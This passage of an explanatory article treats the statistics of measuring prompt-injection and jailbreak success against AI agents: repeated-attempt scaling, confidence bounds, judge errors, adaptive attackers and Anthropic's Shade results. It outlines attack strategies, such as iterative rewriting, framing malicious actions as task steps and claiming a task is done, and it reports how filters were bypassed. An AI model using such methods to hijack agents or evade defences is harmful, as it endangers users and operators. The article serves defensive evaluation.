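*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested small open-weight chat models with repeated runs of the same attack text and with new versions of it. At first, another run of the same text raised the success rate about as much as a new version did. In the fits for the four models with safety training, the benefit of rerunning the same text began to shrink after somewhere between 2 and 15 runs. Testers who report a 15-attempt rate should therefore report what changed between attempts. Anthropic's newer benchmark has about 40 attacks per scenario, enough to use a different one in each of the 15 attempts, but it's unclear from the card whether the testers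 did so.

### Estimating the rate from limited data

If testers have made at least k attempts on each scenario, they can estimate the k-attempt rate without assuming anything about how p varies. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), which gives every task its own success probability, describes the estimator. Take the N recorded attempts on a scenario, of which c succeeded, and calculate the chance that k of them chosen at random include at least one success:

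1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 76%. Putting the observed 10% into the simple formula gives 65%, and this shortcut underestimates the risk on average.

Treating each scenario's observed success rate as exact causes larger errors when testers predict risk over many more attempts than they ran. If an attack has a true success probability of 1% per attempt, there is an 82% chance that 20 attempts will all fail. Testers would then observe a rate of zero and predict that the attack will never succeed. This method therefore understates the risk from persistence, while pooling the same data into one average across all scenarios overstates it.

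### Forecasting thousands of attempts

Running 10,000 attempts on every scenario is expensive, so researchers have looked for patterns that let them extrapolate. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate S after k attempts roughly follows a power law:

−log S(k) = a·k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the kind of input. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log S by the same factor, so plotting −log S against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the result after 10,000 for text, or 7,200 for images and audio. Their forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

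This pattern is surprising because the chance that any single request survives k attempts is (1 − p)^k, where p is the attack's success probability per attempt, and this falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the pattern by how p varies across requests. After k attempts, the surviving requests are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, then the share below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law. The paper proves that the power law appears for large k when the distribution of p has this shape near zero and, under mild conditions, only then.

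The explanation also accounts for an exception in the data from Hughes and colleagues. Attacks on Meta's Llama 3 8B succeeded on every request within the available attempts, so there was no large group of very resistant requests, and the success rate rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues checked their account against those jailbreaks and against attempts at maths problems, neither of which involved agents.

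Later methods estimate the distribution of p directly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each problem. This allows for the possibility that a problem with no successes so far may simply need more attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied the same idea to attacks. If U(n) is the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts, their forecast for a larger number N is

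U(N) ≈ U(n) · (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted distribution. With α = 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share to about 40% of what it was. If 30% of requests have held after 100 attempts, about 12% should hold after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using two chat models, three attack methods and two judges. When they used 100 attempts to forecast the result of 1,000, their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut that treats each observed rate as exact. They also showed that ranking attacks by a single attempt can mislead. On GPT-4.1-mini, random respelling broke fewer requests at first than an attack that adds text written by a trained model, but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, respelling had broken 93% of the requests and the other attack 75%.

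Biroli disputes that the power law has a fixed exponent. In tests with 400 harmful requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. He proposes a distribution with fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution allows. When using 100 attempts to forecast the share of requests that would survive 10,000 on two small Qwen models, his method was off by a factor of about 1.2, while the method from Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

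Biroli also found that the number of requests in a test limits how much of the risk curve it can measure reliably. Once attackers have succeeded on nearly every request, the end of the curve depends on the single hardest one and is a poor guide to the wider population of requests. Even 400 requests were too few in some of his tests, and Anthropic's newer agent benchmark has only 28 scenarios.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast how dangerous the worst of many different inputs will be. A developer might test 1,000 questions and want to know about the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues measure each question's probability p of producing a forbidden answer and convert it to the score −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight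 line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast probability for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for sets of inputs up to three orders of magnitude larger than their test sets. They also tried multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, but the models chose answers rather than acting through tools. The method assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model.

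### Judges that make mistakes

More attempts also give a judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success. If a judge makes this mistake on 0.5% of failed attacks, it has a 39% chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts. An agent that nobody can break would then appear to break in 39% of scenarios.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent unaltered requests to a model. A judge that only looked for phrases of refusal recorded a 100% success rate, a judge that evaluated the content of the answers recorded 50%, and an informal manual review suggested 42%. In Biroli's study, human reviewers agreed with the main automated judge on only 14% of the answers it flagged as harmful from one model. His forecasts held up under stricter judges, but they predict what a judge will record, which may be far from the actual harm. Hughes and colleagues dealt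 with the problem by reading every flagged answer themselves. A program that checks an agent's log for a particular tool call should make fewer of these mistakes.

### Applying the forecasts to agents

Hughes, Schaeffer, Feng, Biroli, Jones and their colleagues tested their forecasts on chat requests, maths problems or multiple-choice questions, so their accuracy may not carry over to agents with tools. The published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 allow a rough check. Starting from the rates after one and ten attempts, 4.7% and 33.6%, each approach gives a different forecast for a hundred:

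| Method | Forecast after 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Simple formula, using only the 4.7% | 99% |
| Beta distribution matched to both rates | 85% |
| Power law through both rates | 68% |
| Measured result | 63% |

The power law gave the closest forecast, but this result comes from one model on one benchmark, and Hughes and colleagues leave out the first few points when they fit their power law. The Beta distribution's forecast was off because the first ten attempts showed little about how many scenarios were almost impossible to break. It might have been better with success counts for each scenario, which Feng and colleagues had.

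The curve for an agent can level off below 100%, because some scenarios may require an action the agent has no tool for. If the email assistant has no forwarding function, no number of attempts will make it forward a file. A power law implies that attacks will eventually succeed in every scenario, which may be reasonable for a chat model because it can in principle produce any text.

The figures for Opus 4.5 can't show whether this happens. Under the mixture described earlier, in which 40% of scenarios have a success probability of 0.08%, attackers would break 82% of scenarios after 1,000 attempts. If 37% of scenarios were instead impossible to break and the rest had a success probability of 7.3%, the rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts would be 4.6%, 33.5% and 63%, nearly the same as the published ones. But the rate would then stay at 63% however long attackers continued. An operator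 who expects 1,000 attempts would have to keep attacking the scenarios that survived the first hundred to find out which is closer to the truth.

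## How many attempts a test needs

The email assistant's 3% failure rate comes from 6 successful attacks in 200 attempts. Another 200 attempts might produce 3 successes or 10. A finite test can only narrow the true rate to a range, and for rare failures that range is often wider than readers would guess from the published percentage.

### Bounds on a rare failure

Suppose for now that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. The standard way to turn a count of successes into a range for p is the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of p that gives a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed count or fewer, and the lower end is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed count or more. For 6 successes in 200 attempts, the interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. If the test were repeated many times, at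 least 95% of the intervals would contain p.

When no attempt succeeds, the lower end is zero and only the upper bound matters. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that every attempt fails, to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to red-teaming: a tester needs 299 clean attempts to support "below 1%" with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to support "below 0.1%". Each success the red team does find raises the requirement:

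| Successes found | 95% upper bound | Attempts for "below 1%" | Attempts for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |

The same arithmetic works for scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. VentureBeat reported that in the equivalent test of Opus 4.8, professional red-teamers attacked 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. No successes in 129 scenarios gives an upper bound of 2.3%, so if the scenarios are a fair sample, up to about one in 44 like them could still fail under similar effort. That is a good result, but an operator whose agent visits thousands of different sites shouldn't treat the risk as zero.

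Reports should say which kind of bound they use. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, found no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios when a policy check screened the agent's actions, and gave an upper bound of 1.58%. The rule of three gives about 1.25% for the same data. The bounds differ because *NetInjectBench* used an approximate two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.

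Showing that one agent is safer than another takes far more attempts than bounding a single agent's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Running both models on the same scenarios reduces the number needed, because some of the variation is common to both and cancels out when the tester compares their results scenario by scenario.

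### Attempts that resemble one another

Attempts are rarely independent. Two hundred attempts on one scenario share its task, its tools and the place where the attacker can insert text, and often one person wrote many of them based on the same idea. If the first few fail, the rest are more likely to fail too, so each adds less information than an attempt on a new scenario would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

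1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of attempts in each group and r is the correlation between two attempts in the same group. If the group makes no difference, r is 0. If all attempts in a group always end the same way, r is 1. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

For 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each and r = 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the 8,000 attempts carry about as much information as 380 independent ones. Doubling the attempts on each scenario would raise this only to about 390, and no number of attempts on these 40 scenarios could raise it above 400. Spreading the original 8,000 attempts over 80 scenarios would give about 730. A red team that wants a better estimate of the average rate should therefore add scenarios before making more attempts on existing ones.

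An r of 0.1 isn't especially pessimistic. When the groups are scenarios, r is the variance of the scenarios' success probabilities divided by p(1 − p), where p is now their average. The imaginary assistant with a 41% success probability in 10 scenarios and 1% in the other 90 has an r of about 0.3.

Miller (2024) measured the effect on ordinary benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. One of them, DROP, has several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, 3.05 times as large, which corresponds to a design effect of about 9. The method also works for red-teaming. If every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the standard error is the standard deviation of the scenarios' success rates divided by the square root of the number of scenarios.

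That doesn't work when every attempt fails, because identical outcomes contain no information about r. The tester then has to assume a value. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact interval and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own success probability drawn from a Beta distribution. For 8,000 failed attempts in 40 scenarios, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.04%. Using the effective sample size of 380 instead gives 0.8%, while the beta-binomial model with r = 0.1 gives about 0.26%. If r were 1, the effective sample size would be 40 and the bound would be 7%.

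### The intervals in the 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues published 95% intervals for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena without saying how they calculated them. For tool-calling agents, the success rate was 4.82%, with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. That width matches the simple binomial formula for about 90,000 independent attempts. The intervals for coding and computer-operating agents match the same formula for about 85,000 and 38,000 attempts. These totals are plausible for a competition with 271,588 attempts, so the intervals almost certainly don't account for clustering.

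The Arena had only 18 tool-calling scenarios, with about 5,000 attempts on each. With r = 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 180 and the interval would run from roughly 1.7% to 7.9%. Even with r = 0.01, it would run from 3.8% to 5.8%. The narrow interval may be reasonable for those 18 scenarios and that pool of attackers, but it is far too narrow for tool-calling agents in general.

The attempts were also clustered by person. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Some participants may have made many attempts with a single strategy, and Dziemian and colleagues kept these attempts in the data because they saw no clear way to remove them. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

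One remedy is to resample the data in whole groups. The tester draws scenarios at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts on each one, recalculates the rate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the rate varies. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, resamples groups of attacks that share a task. *Cortex* (2026), a report on coding agents, also resamples by group and points out that a test with only one group will appear to have no uncertainty.

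Attempts depend more strongly on one another when the attacker learns from each response. *Cortex* counts an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial, and Kaur does the same for an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last. A second independent trial would need a different attacker starting afresh. If five expert campaigns all fail, they count as five trials, and the 95% upper bound on the chance that a sixth would succeed is 45%.

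### Thousands of attacks and few ideas

Attacks that look different can rely on the same idea. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects training. Developers often run an automated attack tool against an agent, keep every attack that works, and train the agent to resist all of them. The study ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded on 33.39%.

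They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three attack methods that hadn't appeared in training. The larger collection gave the weaker defence. The most effective of the three methods hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

The samples are small, and assuming the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the 20-point gap runs from about −1 to 41 points. The same pattern appeared in three of the four combinations of model and training method, but in the other combinations the two collections differed by at most two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained model,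 so the percentages apply to known weak spots. The study is good evidence that a much larger collection doesn't necessarily improve the defence, but only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

He et al. think the tools kept reusing a few strategies, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already complete. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these responded to differences in wording. To measure variety of strategy, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring components. A model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well those components explained attacks from outside the collection. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after about 50 of 250 training steps.

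PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, adds a reward for successful attacks that the known components don't explain. Its score reached about 0.6. When attackers could rewrite their injections about 250 times, they broke PIPETTE-trained agents in at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. But PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks, so greater variety may not explain all of the improvement.

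The study concerns training, but the same problem affects claims about testing. If a vendor says its agent resisted all of 3,000 attacks, the rule of three suggests an attack success rate below 0.1%. But if those attacks are rewordings of 20 ideas, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the sample size is 20 and the upper bound is 14%. Zorz raises a similar doubt about agents tested against "thousands of successful attacks". A buyer should ask how many distinct strategies the attacks used, and how the agent performed against strategies its developer had left out of training.

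### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Running more attempts narrows the confidence interval around the measured violation rate, but it doesn't correct the judge's labeling errors. Suppose an agent's true violation rate is 0.2%, and the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean runs. In 10,000 attempts there will be about 20 violations. The judge will flag about 18 of them along with about 50 clean runs, for a reported rate of about 0.7%, more than three times the true one.

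If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can work backwards. Let s be the share of violations that the judge catches (its sensitivity) and c the share of clean runs that it correctly passes (its specificity). The reported rate is then sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ), where θ is the true rate. Solving for θ gives

θ = (reported rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0068 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.2%. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and c from a human-labelled sample, and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates.

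For rare violations, that sample has to be very large. If the judge wrongly flags 3 of 600 clean runs, its estimated error rate is 0.5%, but the exact interval runs from 0.1% to 1.5%. If the true error rate is in the upper half of that range, false alarms alone could account for the whole reported rate of 0.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when s + c is close to 1. The formula then divides by a number close to zero.

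Having a person read every flagged run is usually easier. In the example, that means reading 68 logs to find the 18 real violations. The two that the judge missed are among the 9,932 unflagged runs, and the tester can estimate how many violations the judge missed only by reading a sample of those runs too.

Some judges miss far more. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle real transactions, the judge caught only about 20% of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge flags nothing in 300 attempts, the flagged rate is probably below 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 5%. Working out how far to adjust the bound requires some human labels.

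Published error rates for judges in agent tests are mostly lower. *LITMUS* (2026), which runs agents on real operating systems, had people check 351 cases and found a 1.99% error rate for the judge that compares the computer's state before and after an attack. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), a test of agents for everyday services such as delivery, reviewers corrected fewer than 5% of the automated verdicts. Two model judges disagreed on 3.4% of the delivery cases, and on 6.0% when the attack came through the user's instructions. These overall figures don't separate missed violations from false alarms, so a tester can't put them into the formula. An overall error of 2% would also be far too high for measuring a violation rate of 0.2%.

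Error rates need checking even when they are named correctly. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of chat models, reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% on 270 responses. The counts show that both figures are shares of all 270 responses. The false positive rate should be a share of the clean responses only, and the false negative rate a share of the violations only. Calculated that way, both rates are about 13%.

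Judges also differ widely in strictness. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five models re-examine 6,840 chat responses that a first judge had flagged as harmful. GPT-6 Astra Pro agreed in 66.5% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 20.0%. Franco counted a response as a successful attack only if at least four of the five agreed. The share of flagged responses that met this threshold ranged from 15.5% to 93.8%, depending on the attack method and the model under attack, so no single correction factor would have worked for every method and model.

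### When to stop

The bounds above assume that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance. Suppose a red team plans 299 attempts to support a claim of "below 1%", finds one success, and decides to continue to 473 attempts, which would still support the claim if no other attempt succeeds. Either test alone has at most a 5% chance of passing an agent whose true rate is 1%. If the team extends the test whenever the first 299 attempts produce exactly one success, the chance rises to 7.6%.

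Restarting the count after every success is much worse. An agent with a 1% rate will produce 300 clean attempts in a row after about 1,900 attempts on average, so a patient tester can eventually get such a run from almost any agent. If the developer changes the agent after a success, restarting the count is fair, but the report should still mention the earlier runs.

Stopping at the first success causes a different error. One attack method in Franco's study does this, and competitors who move on after breaking a scenario are in effect doing the same. If every scenario has a true success rate of 1%, and the tester estimates each rate as one divided by the number of attempts that scenario took, the average of the estimates is expected to be 4.7%. Dividing total successes by total attempts avoids this overestimate, but gives more weight to the hard scenarios, where red-teamers spend most of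 their attempts. If one scenario has a rate of 10% and another 1%, getting one success in each takes about 110 attempts. Two successes in 110 attempts gives a rate of 1.8%, while the average of the two true rates is 5.5%.

Kaur asks testers to publish their sampling plan and decision criteria before they have results. A plan can include an early look at the data if it divides the 5% risk of error between the looks. If each of two looks were allotted 2.5%, the first would need 368 clean attempts instead of 299.

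### Attacks nobody tried

All of these calculations apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. If a red team hides instructions only in the body of emails and makes 3,000 independent attempts without success, it can claim a rate below 0.1% for attacks of that kind, but the assistant might still obey every instruction hidden in a calendar invitation. Kaur states formally that a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless some assumption links the test's inputs to those the agent will meet there.

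Testers can at least check how good their search is by running it on an agent with a known weakness. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it would also break 85% of acceptable systems, the same failure reduces the odds by only a third. The attack success rate on unsafe systems is 90% in both cases, so testers also need the rate on acceptable systems to judge how much a failed campaign should reassure them.

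This kind of check covers only weaknesses similar to the planted one. In the Arena, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Against three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes came faster for a period between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. A red team that stopped at 4,000 attempts on one of those models would have calculated a narrow interval around a success rate that was about to rise.

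## How attackers, settings and safeguards change the rate

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming tool called Shade had succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts to hijack Claude Opus 5 across 40 coding scenarios. In September, a stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93%. Most of the increase came from the stronger attacker, though a change in the safeguards explains part of it. A violation rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, attacker, setting and safeguards that was tested.

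### What happens when the attacker adapts

Static benchmarks take little work to run and are easy to repeat, because the tester only replays recorded attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using a method they thought would suit each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

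Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes several texts, scores them by running them against the defended system, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. In one version, a language model writes the attacks, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights so that it writes more of the kinds that score well. In another, a language model repeatedly rewrites the best attacks so far. A third uses the target model's internals to calculate which wording changes would help, but the researchers found this approach unreliable. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

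Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted data, for example with special delimiters, so the model can tell it from instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks, recorded attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the rewriting attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One technique presented the malicious action as a step that the user's task required, so repeating the task is little help against it. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with recorded attacks to 96% with the rewriting attack.

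Nasr and colleagues tested four filters, which are programs that scan text for injections. Their attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either, though Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

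Each test followed the defence's original evaluation, so these rates can't be used to rank the defences. Some of the underlying models are old by late-2026 standards, so the absolute rates may not apply to current agents. The finding most likely to carry over is the gap between static and adaptive results on the same system. An operator can't tell from a 98% or 99% success rate against recorded attacks whether a defence would stop 4% or 90% of attacks from someone who had studied it.

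It is less clear now whether people or automated attackers are stronger. On a subset of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that the human participants collectively broke 100%, compared with 69% for the rewriting attack. OpenAI later reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The two comparisons used different targets and probably different amounts of effort, so they don't contradict each other. But a test that relied on people alone in 2026 could miss most of what a trained automated attacker would find.

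### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when most new models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Anthropic retired the benchmark built from the Agent Red Teaming challenge for this reason. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI's tests of direct attacks are now saturated too, with GPT-6 Astra resisting 99.99% of the attacks.

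A saturated score doesn't show whether agents have become hard to hijack or have only learned to recognise familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues suspect.

Adding newer attacks can make a benchmark informative again. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Anthropic adopted as the replacement, grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804 between July and September. Over the same period, the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although some requests in the later test went to a different model. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% in Anthropic's July card and 27.0% in OpenAI's September card, which used the larger collection. A reader who compared a July score with a September one could easily attribute a higher rate to the model rather than to the harder test.

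Developers' choice of which models to report also lowers the rates. Red-teamers in Gray Swan's competitions tailor their attacks to the models they target, so those models do worse on the resulting benchmark. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic now reports only models that were not targets in the competitions, so every reported model faces attacks written for other models. That is reasonable for comparing the reported models with one another, but the rates don't measure how a model does against an attacker who targets it specifically.

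### How Shade is trained

Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers. Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it without further training against the newest models on the same scenarios. In the coding test, Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total.

Shade has been trained on the exact tasks in the test, which few real attackers could do, but not against the model whose score Anthropic reports. If a new model resists the tricks that worked on its predecessors, Shade's success rate will fall, even if a few days of training against the new model would have restored it.

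The September results suggest that this matters. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on a more varied set of attacks. These are the results for agents with extended reasoning, where a probe is a program that inspects incoming data for injections:

| Coding test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
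| Opus 4.8, July | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, September, earlier Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, September, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

In July, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the per-attempt rate to about a twelfth. In September, replacing the earlier Shade with the stronger one multiplied the rate by 34. The stronger Shade also breaks Opus 5 in every scenario, with or without probes, so the scenario break rate is no longer useful for comparing some models.

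The July result also shows how unevenly failures can fall. A rate of 0.56% means about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the expected number of broken scenarios would be

40 × [1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200] ≈ 27

Shade succeeded in only 13 scenarios, and in about 1.7% of its attempts within those. The failures of Opus 4.8 were also concentrated. If its 7.03% failure rate had been the same in every scenario, at least one attack would almost certainly have succeeded in each of the 40. Instead, 17 scenarios had no successful attacks in 200 attempts each, and the other 23 had an average rate of about 12%. An operator deciding which jobs to give the agent would learn more from a list of the scenarios where attacks succeeded than from either average.

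### Whether these tests are too generous to attackers

Anthropic calls the threat model behind Shade deliberately permissive. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting and that each further attempt makes detection more likely. It regards the 90.93% figure as a stress-test result, not a forecast.

There is some evidence that attackers succeed more often when they know how a defence works, and an experiment by Nasr and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference. They tested a defence called MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, MELON flags it, because the instruction must have come from the data. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full information about how it worked. Secrecy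 therefore lowered the success rate, but most attacks still succeeded. Participants in the human competition also had limited information and feedback, and they succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues evaluated.

The argument about repeated attempts is weaker for widely sold products. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial coding agent, build a test repository and practise attacks on the agent there. The vendor may notice, but the eventual victim sees only the final version of the attack. An attacker who finds text that works reliably can then send it to every customer, and Anthropic points out that one email can compromise every agent that summarises it. A bank's internal agent with private tools and unusual rules is much harder to practise on.

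A permissive test is a reasonable way to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve and to compare models under attack. It is much less useful for predicting how many incidents to expect next month, which also depends on how many people attempt attacks. Anthropic plans to use the stronger version of Shade as its main coding benchmark, which seems right because some models had begun to look almost invulnerable against the earlier one.

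### Coding, tools, browsers and desktops

In early 2026, attackers' success seemed to depend mostly on the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February system card, reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

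These last two percentages are exactly 11/14 and 8/14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. If the February test also had 14, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in three fewer scenarios with safeguards than without. VentureBeat describes the coding and desktop results as the same attack moved from one system to another, but in Anthropic's later cards, each setting has its own scenarios, and Gray Swan optimises the attacks separately for each. The contrast is still large enough to show that a clean result in coding doesn't transfer to a desktop.

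Later results don't support a general rule that coding is safe and desktops are dangerous. Anthropic's September card gives these rates for agents with extended reasoning and no injection probes:

| Setting and attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.3% (7 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |
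| Computer use, Shade | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) |
| Browser, attacks written for Opus 4.7 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0.28% (2 of 110) |

The percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded, and the counts in brackets are the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. Sonnet 5 was the hardest of the three models to hijack in coding and in the browser, but the easiest in computer use. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 were by far the easiest to hijack in coding.

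Which setting is most vulnerable can depend on the attacker. On Gray Swan's benchmark of recorded attacks, Fable 5.1's attack success rates after 15 attempts were 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for calling other tools such as email. Under Shade, the per-attempt rate was more than a hundred times higher for coding than for computer use. In the 2025 Arena, tool-calling agents were the weakest group. A reported rate for "coding" or "browser use" therefore applies to a particular set of scenarios and attacks, and operators shouldn't assume it holds for all agents that write code or read websites.

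For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the browser test is much closer to a static benchmark than an adaptive one, although Anthropic called it adaptive in July. According to the September card, red-teamers generated the attacks by testing against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. The attacks still came from experts, and Anthropic kept the test environments out of training.

More reasoning can raise or lower the rate. In July, extended reasoning lowered Opus 4.8's rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. Testers can also get this setting wrong. Gray Swan found that the Claude 5 runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning, because a default had changed. Anthropic's July card gave Opus 5 a rate of 0.39% for computer use without reasoning, but the rate in the corrected September test was 3.57%, about nine times as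 high.

### What input probes and fallbacks do

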